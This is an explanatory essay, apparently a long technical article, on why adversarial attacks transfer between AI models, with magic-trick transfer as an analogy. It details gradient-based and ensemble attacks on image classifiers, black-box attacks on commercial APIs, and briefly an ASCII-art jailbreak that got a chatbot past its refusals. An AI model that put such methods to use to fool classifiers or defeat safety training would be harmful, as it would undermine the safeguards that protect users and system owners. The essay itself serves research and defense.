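# Why adversarial attacks transfer between AI models and magic tricks transfer between people

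## What it means for an attack or a trick to transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or composed to make an AI model get it wrong. Many such inputs also work on models that their maker never used, which researchers call transfer. Magic tricks transfer between people in a similar way. A trick that deceives the first people a magician tries it on will usually deceive most of a later audience too. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compares adversarial examples to perceptual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change its apparent length. Psychologists have long used such illusions to study how perception works.

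### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. It receives a picture as a list of numbers. In one widely used test collection, each handwritten digit is 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier multiplies these numbers by weights and adds up the products, and most modern classifiers repeat this through many layers, with a simple non-linear step between them. It ends up with one score per category, ten for the digits, and its answer is the category with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels of a large set of example pictures.

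A perturbation is the change that turns an ordinary input into an adversarial one, and it is often too small for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of how such a small change can have a large effect. A single-layer classifier computes a score w·x, the sum of each pixel times its weight. Adding a perturbation η changes the score to w·x + w·η. Someone who knows the weights can raise every pixel that has a positive weight and lower every pixel that has a negative one, each by the same small amount ε. If there are n pixels and the average size of a weight is m, the score grows by ε × m × n. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.5 and an ε of 0.01, the score grows by 3.92, although each pixel changes by at most a hundredth of its range.

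Goodfellow and colleagues found that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for a similar method to work. It uses the gradient instead of the weights. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the model's error. In their best-known example, the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled a picture of a panda. When they changed the pixels by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, GoogLeNet labelled the panda a gibbon with high confidence.

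### Language models and jailbreaks

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and returns another text. It calculates how likely each word or word fragment is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on vast amounts of text, from which it learns general patterns (pre-training), and then train it further for particular purposes (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

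A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a chatbot that refused when a forbidden term appeared in plain English. It gave the harmful information when the attacker drew the term in ASCII art, a picture made of typed characters. Vision-language models take both images and text and reply in text, so an attacker can also put the jailbreak in an image's pixels.

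Deciding whether a jailbreak has worked is harder than checking a label. In the procedure described by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, the attacker transforms a harmful request P into a new prompt T(P), the model M returns the response M(T(P)), and a judge decides, yes or no, whether the response fulfils P. The judge compares the response with P without seeing T(P), which may no longer resemble P. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack has its intended effect. Xu and colleagues warn against relying on this rate alone, since an attack with a high rate may still fail to repeat its success from run to run.

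### Source, target and the attacker's aim

An attacker builds an attack on the source model, also called the surrogate, and then tries it on the target model without further adjustment. The attack transfers if it succeeds on the target. Transfer matters for security because the gradient recipe needs the weights of the source model but nothing from the target.

Researchers noticed transfer in 2013, when they first noticed adversarial examples in deep networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues called it the most intriguing fact about these examples. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used it to attack commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They sent each service 800 queries, trained a simple substitute model on the answers and made adversarial examples on the substitute. Amazon's classifier got 96.19% of the examples wrong, and Google's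 got 88.94% wrong.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. This difference matters a lot for transfer. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) count a targeted attack as transferred only if the source and target models both give the attacker's chosen label. On a classifier with 1,000 categories, an untargeted attack on the panda can succeed with any of 999 labels, but a targeted one needs a specific label. Jailbreaks are closer to targeted attacks, because a garbled or evasive reply does not fulfil the request.

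### Universal and transferable

An attack is universal if it works across many inputs or requests on one model, and transferable if it works across models. The field's vocabulary can blur the two. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) searched for a single faint pattern that would change a classifier's answer when added to almost any photograph. They distinguished this from transfer, but then used the term "cross-model universality" when they tested the same patterns on other networks. In *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) separate the terms more clearly. They call an attack transferable if it works across models, universal if it works across images, and physically robust if it works across environments, meaning changes of distance, angle or lighting.

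Two adversarial patterns can be about equally universal, meaning they work on similar shares of pictures, yet transfer to other models at different rates. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made a pattern for the network GoogLeNet that changed its answers on 78.9% of 50,000 photographs, and another for VGG-19 that changed that network's answers on 77.8%. When they swapped the patterns, the VGG-19 pattern changed GoogLeNet's answers 53.6% of the time, but the GoogLeNet pattern changed VGG-19's answers only 39.8% of the time. Perturbations can also transfer without being universal. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated a new one for each picture, and perturbations made this way often transfer.

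### Method, effect and misdirection

Magicians distinguish the method of a trick, which is what they secretly do, from its effect, which is what the spectator experiences. In the French Drop, a standard coin trick, the magician appears to pass a coin from one hand to the other but keeps it in the first hand. Keeping the coin is the method, and the effect is that the coin seems to have vanished when the other hand opens empty.

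Misdirection steers the spectator away from the method. Magicians and psychologists now use the word more broadly than in ordinary speech, where it suggests making people look the wrong way. *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* (Kuhn, Caffaratti and colleagues, 2014) sorts its forms by the mental process the magician manipulates: perception, memory or reasoning. A spectator may never see the hidden coin, see a clue and forget it, or remember everything and still draw the wrong conclusion.

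Kuhn and colleagues note that a distraction is futile if it makes people miss the effect, and that misdirection has failed if they see the method or work it out afterwards. A trick therefore succeeds only if spectators notice the effect but don't discover the method. This is a stricter requirement than for an untargeted attack on a classifier, which succeeds if it causes any wrong label.

A magic trick transfers when it works on a spectator it wasn't designed for. The analogy with AI models is loose here, because a magician has no access to anyone's "weights" and few tricks are developed on a single person. The closest equivalent to a source model is the rehearsal audience on whom the magician tested and adjusted the trick. The distinction between universal and transferable carries over more easily. A sleight is universal if it hides a coin, a ball or a ring equally well, and transferable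 if it deceives many different spectators.

### How to count transfer

A transfer rate is a fraction, and researchers disagree about what to count in both the numerator and the denominator. An invented example shows how much these choices affect the rate. An attacker has 100 photographs and three image classifiers, A, B and C. The attacker uses each classifier in turn to make an altered set of the photographs, then runs every set through all three. The table shows how many of the 100 photographs in each set each classifier got wrong.

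| Photographs | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Altered to fool A | 65 | 40 | 48 |
| Altered to fool B | 33 | 50 | 45 |
| Altered to fool C | 12 | 18 | 90 |

The attack built on A transfers better to B than to C once we subtract the errors each model makes with no attack. Under attack, B gets 40 photographs wrong and C gets 48, but with no attack B gets 10 wrong and C gets 30. The attack therefore adds 30 errors on B and 18 on C. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) counted only images that the target had judged correctly before the attack. If we assume that a photograph misjudged before the attack stays misjudged after it, their rule gives 30 out of 90 (33%) for B and 18 out of 70 (26%) for C.

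The table is also lopsided, since the attack built on A adds 18 errors on C but the attack built on C adds only 7 on A. For this reason, Mamede and colleagues treated each direction as a separate case, which gave them 3,540 source-target pairs from 60 detectors. Real tables can be very uneven. When Papernot and colleagues compared different kinds of model on handwritten digits, a decision tree, which answers by a chain of simple tests, misjudged 47% to 89% of the adversarial examples and a deep network misjudged 1% to 38%, depending on the source.

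Another correction is to leave out attacks that failed on the source, the model they were built for, because they have little to transfer. In the table, the attack on A produced 60 new errors on A, and the attack on B produced 40 on B. Suppose that every photograph that newly fooled the other model had also newly fooled the source. Then 30 of A's 60 successes carried over to B, a rate of 50%, while 28 of B's 40 carried over to A, a rate of 70%. Transfer from A to B produced slightly more new errors, 30 against 28, but transfer from B to A is clearly stronger as a share of the attacks that succeeded on their source.

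The first count matters to the target's owner because it shows how much damage to expect. The second is better for studying transfer itself because it removes most of the difference in how hard each source was to attack. Using the same name for both can cause confusion. In the survey by Gu and colleagues, "fooling rate" sometimes means the share of images that the target gets wrong and sometimes the share of source-fooling examples that also fool the target. *TREND* (2020) gives a real example of the second meaning, in which 8,166 of the 9,085 adversarial images from a network called ResNet-18 transferred, or 90%. *TRS* (2021) has the strictest definition, which requires both models to be right on the original and wrong on the altered version. If B had already misjudged 4 of the 60 photographs that newly fooled A, this rule would drop them and give 30 out of 56, or 54%. Depending on the definition,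 the transfer rate from A to B is therefore 40%, 33%, 50% or 54%.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) counts a jailbreak as transferring when a prompt optimised for one language model brings out harmful behaviour in a different one. Its example is a prompt built for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that also worked on the much smaller OPT-125m. That success is hard to interpret without knowing how often OPT-125m would have answered the same request without the jailbreak.

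The number of attempts an attacker gets also matters. In the study by Mamede and colleagues, attacks succeeded 7.21% of the time with one method and 19.52% with another, averaged over all other sources. Picking the best source and method for each image raised the rate to 64.48%, even after leaving out sources that shared the target's exact design or contained all of its manipulated training images. This is an upper bound, because a real attacker would not know in advance which version to send, but a low average is still poor evidence that a model is safe.

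The same arithmetic applies to magic. Suppose a magician films ten performances of the French Drop, along with some clips in which the coin really changes hands. Each spectator watches one clip and says which hand holds the coin. The numbers, again invented, are percentages of wrong answers.

| Clip | Rehearsal audience | New audience | Amateur magicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin really changes hands | 4 | 6 | 2 |
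| Coin secretly stays, all ten performances | 70 | 66 | 18 |
| Coin secretly stays, the six that fooled most of the rehearsal audience | 92 | 86 | 26 |

Some people name the wrong hand even when there is no trick, presumably because their attention wandered. After subtracting these errors, the ten performances raised the error rate by 60 points in the new audience and 16 points among the amateur magicians. For the six performances that worked in rehearsal, the increases were 80 and 24 points. Working magicians probably drop most tricks that fail in rehearsal, so impressions of how well magic transfers come mostly from tricks that have already passed a test.

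A classifier can process the original photograph and then the altered one with no memory of the first, but a spectator who has watched the honest clip comes to the trick forewarned. Experimenters therefore need to show the two versions to different spectators. They can measure how often a group errs without the trick, but they can't identify and exclude the individuals who would have erred anyway. A wrong answer about the hand is also only partial evidence that the trick worked, because the spectator may still suspect how it was done.

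Explaining transfer means identifying what two models, or two spectators, must have in common for the same input to fool both. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that a jailbreak's success on the target model depends on how strong it is on the source model and on how similarly the two models represent text internally. Among deepfake detectors, the shared trait that mattered most changed with the attack method. For people, the obvious candidate is a common cognitive architecture, but amateur magicians have that too, so if they are harder to fool, something else must explain it.

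## How a perturbation made on one image classifier fools another

A perturbation made on one classifier can fool another if the same change in the pixels raises both models' error. The models need to be only slightly similar in which changes raise their error. We can show this with a short calculation that uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's answer is. For a classifier, the loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so a confident correct answer has a loss close to 0.

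### One step along the source's gradient

The attacker gives a picture to the source model and computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixel values. The perturbation is this gradient rescaled to length ε. The attacker adds it to the picture and sends the result to the target model.

If the step is small, the target's loss changes by roughly the dot product of the perturbation and the target's own gradient, the same sum as w·η for the single-layer classifier but with the gradient in place of the weights. This gives

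increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖target gradient‖ · cos θ

where ‖target gradient‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the step makes the target more accurate.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. In n dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of 1/√n with any given gradient, which here is about 0.0026. Random noise therefore changes the loss very little, and lowers it as often as it raises it. If the source's gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's gradient (an angle of 84 degrees), a step along it raises the target's loss about 39 times as much as a typical random step of the same size that happens to raise the loss.

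Suppose the target gives the correct label a probability of 90%, its gradient has length 5, and the perturbation has length 4, which changes each number by about 1% of its range. If the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient is 0.1, the loss rises by 4 × 5 × 0.1 = 2. The probability of the correct label then falls to 12%, and another label will probably overtake it. Random noise of the same length would typically move the probability by about five percentage points, up or down. An attacker who had the target's own gradient could raise the loss by the same amount with a perturbation a tenth as long.

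### What decides how much of the attack carries over

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives this formula by defining an attack's transferability as the loss that the target reaches on the altered input, ℓ(y, x + δ, w). Here x is the original input, y its correct label, δ the perturbation computed on the source, and w the target's weights. This loss is a matter of degree, unlike a success rate, and it can be high or low whether or not the target's predicted label changes.

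Demontis and colleagues used three measures to predict how well an attack transfers. The first is the size of the target's input gradient, which limits the damage any small perturbation can do. The second is gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the source's and target's input gradients. It equals the share of the maximum damage that remains when the attacker has to use the source's gradient in place of the target's. The third is the variability of the source's loss surface. To measure it, they retrained the source on different samples of the same kind of data and calculated how much its loss at a given point varied. If the loss varies a lot, the attack may be exploiting a quirk of one training sample that the target doesn't share.

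The experiments used small two-class problems. In one, models told handwritten 8s from 9s. Each target model was trained on 5,900 digits and each source model on a separate 5,900. In another, models looked for malware among about 125,000 Android apps. To keep the malware working, the attacker could only add features to an app, not remove them. The models included linear classifiers, support vector machines with curved boundaries, small neural networks and random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. Each type had a complex version and a simpler one that was restricted more tightly during training.

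Simpler target models had smaller gradients and resisted attack better. Simpler source models produced attacks that transferred better on average, even when those models had trained on only a fifth of the source data. But these attacks required larger, more visible changes. Attacks also lost less of their effect in transfer when the source and target were more closely aligned. For poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data, the best sources were instead generally about as complex as the target.

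Attacks can transfer even to the random forests, where the formula doesn't apply because decision trees have no gradient. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack built on another model raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which was enough to change the tree's classification.

A source network can also be too simple for its attacks to transfer well. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Wu, Zhu and colleagues made attacks on many networks and tried them on a large one, VGG-19. The best sources were accurate but had relatively few parameters. On a set of small colour pictures, they also made attacks on LeNet, an old and simple network that was right only 76.9% of the time. These attacks fooled two modern networks on about 31% of pictures, while attacks between those two succeeded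 on 86% in one direction and 93% in the other.

### How aligned large networks are

Demontis and colleagues worked with small models, and the gradients of large ones can be much less aligned. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues compared five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was 0.01 to 0.04. They called the gradients almost orthogonal and concluded that Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of transfer, in which the perturbation lines up with the model's weights, does not hold at this scale.

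The formula supports a milder conclusion, that weak alignment can still fool another network if the step is long. A cosine of 0.01 to 0.04 is about 4 to 16 times the typical size for a random direction, and random cosines would average nearly zero over many pictures. The steps were also long. The perturbations changed pixel values by about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255, a length of about 35 in the units of the example above. At that size, between 61% and 95% of the pictures also fooled a network other than the source. When Liu and colleagues used perturbations of 1.2 to 1.6, the range fell to between 0% and 16%.

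Random noise of about the same strength as the larger perturbation caused errors on 14% to 33% of pictures, so some of the damage at that size had nothing to do with alignment. The formula is also less accurate for steps this long, because the gradient changes along the way. Researchers still find it useful as a guide. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) analyses a single gradient step to argue that one attack method should transfer better than another, provided the target's gradient doesn't change too fast along the step.

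### Why transfer is asymmetric

The angle between two models' gradients is the same whichever model an attack is built on, so alignment can't explain why attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other. Wu and colleagues found that, between two ImageNet networks, attacks built on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of pictures, while attacks built on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 on only 15.9%.

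One possible reason is that the formula includes the length of the target's gradient but not the source's. If model B's gradient is three times as long as model A's, a perturbation made on A raises B's loss three times as much as a perturbation of the same size made on B raises A's. Targets also differ in how much their loss can rise before the label changes. But Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient sizes are not a fair measure of vulnerability across different types of model, so gradient length can be only part of the explanation.

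Another reason is that some source models have noisier gradients. Wu and colleagues suggested that a gradient combines a broad trend, which other accurate models share, with local fluctuations specific to one model. To separate the two, they made many copies of an image, added random noise to each, and averaged the gradients computed on them. This average had a higher cosine similarity to the target model's gradient than the ordinary gradient did, and the similarity rose with the number of copies.

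They then split the ordinary gradient of a source network, ResNet-34, into the part along this average and the remainder. For the picture they plotted, a small step along either part fooled ResNet-34. A small step along the average also changed DenseNet-121's classification, but even a large step along the remainder did not. Averaging also made whole attacks transfer better. With the same number of gradient calculations per picture, the success rate of attacks from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 rose from 50.1% to 80.6%. The rate for attacks from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 rose from 24.1% to 49.2%, so averaging improved transfer in the weak direction without removing the asymmetry.

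### How an attack overfits its source

A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. An attack can similarly overfit its source model. Most attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, which lets them follow the source model's loss surface closely, including fluctuations that the target model's surface lacks.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested how well current attacks transfer, using the same 1,000 pictures for each, in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Their main source model was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. The targets included other convolutional networks, such as VGG-16, and vision transformers, such as ViT and Swin, which cut the picture into patches and compare them with one another. No attack could change a pixel value by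 more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each model got wrong.

| Attack built on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Ten small steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 28.1 | 14.5 |
| Momentum, corrected with gradients from nearby points | 99.6 | 70.8 | 53.5 | 31.9 |

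Ten small steps doubled the error rate on the source model but lowered it on every other model in the table. Adding momentum, a running average of the gradients from earlier steps, more than reversed that drop. Using gradients from nearby points raised the other models' error rates further, as the experiments by Wu and colleagues would suggest. The rates include errors the models would make without an attack, which may account for part of ViT's 7.5%.

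More steps do not always reduce transfer. Wu and colleagues found that five steps usually transferred better than one, especially between networks of similar design, though from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 five steps lowered the transfer rate from 19.1% to 15.9%. Each of their steps covered a third of the allowed change, compared with a tenth in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The larger steps may have kept the attack from following the finest details of the source network.

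### Why targeted attacks rarely transfer

The 2016 study by Liu and colleagues also showed that transfer depends heavily on the attacker's aim. Perturbations optimised to produce one chosen label worked on the source network every time, but other networks gave that label for only 0% to 4% of the pictures. Larger perturbations didn't help.

"Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks" investigates why attacks transfer by mapping how five networks label altered versions of one photograph of an anemone fish. Theiimage was changed step by step in two directions, along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction at right angles to it. The region where a network still recognised the fish had much the same boundary in all five, so a change large enough to take the picture out of one network's region usually took it out of the others' too. Further out, the networks gave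 different wrong labels. Each network gave at most 21 of its 1,000 labels across the whole map, so an attacker who only followed the gradient had little chance of reaching a label picked in advance.

A test on the full set of pictures supported the result from the single photograph. When an untargeted attack built on VGG-16 fooled two networks, they gave the same wrong label only 13% to 35% of the time. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) explains the difference between untargeted and targeted attacks through features, the patterns that a network's inner layers detect. An untargeted attack can push these features in any unrelated direction, while a targeted one has to push them towards a particular category in a model that the attacker can't inspect.

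Newer methods have made targeted transfer much more common, though results vary widely. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, one attack made ResNet-50 give the chosen label for every picture, but it made VGG-16 do so for only 6.2% of pictures and ViT for 0.9%. Another attack, which learns which image transformations to combine before computing each gradient, also succeeded every time on ResNet-50, and it succeeded for 80.5% of pictures on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT.

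### Attacking several models at once

Liu and colleagues' remedy in 2016 was to optimise one perturbation against several source models together, which is called an ensemble attack. They built targeted attacks on four of their five networks and tried them on the fifth. The success rate rose to between 38% and 46% when the fifth was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The attacks worked best on the ResNets, probably because the ensemble always included two other ResNets. Untargeted ensemble attacks fooled the fifth network on at least 94% of pictures, with smaller perturbations than the single-source attacks needed.

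A simple model shows why averaging gradients from several source networks helps. Suppose the gradients of any two networks, including the target, have equal length and a cosine of 0.03. When the attacker averages k source gradients, the part they share adds up, while the parts unique to each network partly cancel. The cosine between the average and the target's gradient is then 0.03 × k / √(k + 0.03 × k(k − 1)). This is 0.03 for one source, 0.057 for four and 0.14 for 64. However many sources the attacker adds, it can't exceed √0.03, or about 0.17, because part of the target's gradient is unique to the target.

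The results from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues fit the first part of this curve. Making momentum attacks on an ensemble of four convolutional networks instead of ResNet-50 alone raised the error rate from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin.

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built targeted attacks on up to 64 models and tested them on newer designs, including Swin and the convolutional network ConvNeXt. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of source models, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. With their strongest method, attacks meant to produce the label "car" succeeded 65% of the time on a version of Swin and 58% on ConvNeXt.

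With plain averaging, the individual gradients in these large ensembles of up to 30 sources increasingly cancelled out, until the combined gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped making progress. Liu and colleagues avoided this with methods that favour directions that the sources' gradients share.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Most of the early work compared convolutional networks with one another, and recent measurements show that attacks on them often transfer less well to transformers. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), a standard momentum attack built on ResNet-34 succeeded 37% to 47% of the time on three other convolutional networks, but 12% to 26% of the time on four transformers and convolutional-transformer hybrids.

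Attacks often transfer more easily from transformers to convolutional networks than in the opposite direction. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that every attack it tested did far better from the transformer ViT-B/16 to the convolutional network Inception-v3 than the other way round. Wang and colleagues' results suggest the same. Among attacks that modify the source model or the way it computes gradients, the median success rate was 26% from ResNet-50 to ViT and 50% from ViT to ResNet-50. The comparison is rough because the methods differed between the two directions.

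*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested models that classify medical images and found that attacks transferred between transformers 91% to 93% of the time, compared with 72% to 82% between convolutional networks, so transformers are not simply harder to fool. How well attacks transfer between the two designs also depends on the attack. The strongest untargeted attack in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues computes gradients under many random transformations. When made on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, it fooled ViT, a transformer, on 90.6% of pictures.

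Whether a model is robust, meaning trained to resist attacks, can matter more than its design. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and found that those of robust targets aligned better with those of robust sources than with those of ordinary ones, even when the robust source had a very different design and size. However, attacks made using a source with a particular defence were less effective against ordinary models.

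*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended models by robustness, used one from each tenth of the ranking to generate attacks, and found no clear link between a model's robustness and how well its attacks transferred. With only ten source models, the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

These comparisons can't show that similarity causes transfer, because the models differ in many ways at once. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) comes closer to showing this by fine-tuning source models until their internal features resemble those of a second model. In its examples, where the second model is a vision transformer, attacks built on the fine-tuned source fooled the transformer, while attacks built on the original source failed.

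## Why separately trained networks share weaknesses

Two networks can start from different random weights, train on different pictures and still have gradients that are more similar than expected by chance. The most likely reason is that both learn from the same kind of data. Pictures contain many faint patterns that help predict the label. If two networks rely on the same pattern, a small change to the picture that disturbs it raises the loss of both.

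A pattern can be both faint and useful. Suppose, for example, that each picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. In pictures of frogs, half of these numbers average 0.005 higher than usual and the other half 0.005 lower, arranged in a fine checkerboard. In pictures of other animals, the checkerboard is reversed. Each number also varies at random by about 0.1 from picture to picture, so nobody would see the pattern.

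A classifier can detect the checkerboard by adding up the numbers on one set of squares and subtracting the numbers on the other. This score averages +15.4 for frogs and −15.4 for other animals, with a random spread of about 5.5, so its sign gives the right answer for 99.7% of pictures. But an attacker can give the average frog the score of the average non-frog by moving every number 0.01 against the pattern. Any two networks trained on enough of these pictures will probably learn to use the checkerboard, and both will then have gradients that point partly along it.

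### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that ordinary photographs are full of such patterns. They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker changes every picture in the most damaging way allowed. The checkerboard is useful but not robust. Normal training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones.

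To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They picked a new class for each training picture, perturbed the picture until the network gave that class, and changed the label to match. The perturbations had a length of at most 0.5, slightly less than the attack on the checkerboard needs, so a person would still see a dog in a picture labelled "frog". They then trained a new network on the altered pictures and labels, and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

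One version of the experiment used a random new class for each picture. The other moved every label to the next class in the list, so every dog was labeled a frog. The second version is the stricter test, because everything a person can see in the training pictures would lead a network to the wrong answer. A network that learned only what dogs look like would call every unaltered picture of a dog a frog and score about zero.

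The new network got 63.3% of clean pictures right in the random version and 43.7% in the stricter one. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. The perturbation that made the first network answer "frog" must therefore have contained something also found in pictures of real frogs. A control experiment used perturbations from a robust network, which should not rely on non-robust features. The table gives the percentage of clean pictures the new network got right.

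| New label | Perturbations from an ordinary network | Perturbations from a robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Random class | 63.3 | 25.2 |
| Next class in the list | 43.7 | 5.8 |

In the stricter version, the new network could also use the visible features and output the next class. It output the next class for only 16.2% of clean pictures when the perturbations came from an ordinary network, but for 65.5% when they came from a robust one. The new network had relied more on the hidden features in the ordinary network's perturbations than on the visible features.

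The method also worked on larger photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes, with scores of 87.9% and 64.4%. These scores are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original categories that make up the nine classes are dogs. Unless the test set contains equal numbers of each class, a classifier that always answers "dog" would score about 58%.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They started from unrelated pictures and changed each one until it produced the same activations in a robust network as a given training picture. A network trained normally on the resulting set got 85.4% of clean pictures right, and 48.2% under attack with perturbations of length 0.25. For a network trained normally on the original pictures, the figures were 95.3% and 4.5%. Weakness to attack therefore depends partly on the training data.

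The relabelling experiment bears on transfer because the new network has no access to the first one except through its perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the stricter relabelled set. The designs that then scored higher on clean pictures were also, when given ordinary training instead, fooled more often by attacks built on the original ResNet-50. The same held for targeted attacks. Five designs are a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if attacks transfer through features that both networks use.

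### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

The online journal Distill published several replies. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. A simple classifier limited to robust features scored 23.5% after training on the random version, so such traces explain some of that version's result. After training on the stricter version it scored 6.8%, below chance, so the stricter version's result is much better evidence for non-robust features.

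Eric Wallace, another commenter, suggested that the new network was copying the first one, since networks can learn from a trained model's labels even when those labels look wrong. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment worked across different designs, so the new network could not be copying weights. It could be copying the features that the first network used, but that was consistent with their own hypothesis. If those features were useless on real pictures, copying them would not help with clean photographs.

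Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised a more serious problem by building adversarial examples that hardly transfer. Nakkiran trained eleven ResNet-18 networks from different random starting weights, one as the target and ten for comparison. Each step of the attack pushed the target towards the wrong class and the other ten towards the right one. The resulting perturbation mostly exploited quirks of the target rather than weaknesses the networks shared.

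Nakkiran then repeated the stricter relabelling experiment with these perturbations. All figures in the table are percentages, and "new network" in the third column means one not used to build the attack.

| Attack | Source gives chosen label | New network gives chosen label | Clean pictures right after relabelling | "Next class" answers after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit on each pixel | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
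| Nakkiran's, limit on each pixel | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Standard, limit on total length | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total length | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

When the perturbations did not transfer, a network trained on them learned almost nothing about the correct labels. It learned the visible features instead and gave the shifted answers. Even the standard attack, which limits the change to each pixel, produced more shifted answers than correct ones. How much a network learns from the hidden features rather than the visible ones therefore depends on the kind of perturbation.

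Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Each picture was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% were mislabelled. A simple classifier could withstand very large changes to these pictures. But a ResNet-18 trained until it memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a perturbation about a ninetieth as large. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data.

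These results show that not all adversarial examples come from useful features. Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had never meant to claim otherwise, and that Nakkiran's examples strengthened the link between features and transfer. I think they are right about transfer, although Nakkiran tested only networks of a single design. Nakkiran also objected that their formal definition is too loose, because under it every data set has non-robust features. The experiments therefore support the theory better than the definition does.

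### How many weak directions two networks share

If the shared features come from the data, it should be possible to build an attack from the data alone. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, did this with handwritten 3s and 7s, without using any model's gradient. They subtracted the average picture of one digit from the average of the other and moved each test picture a fixed distance along the difference, towards the wrong digit. The digits stayed easy to read, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network (in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer), and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

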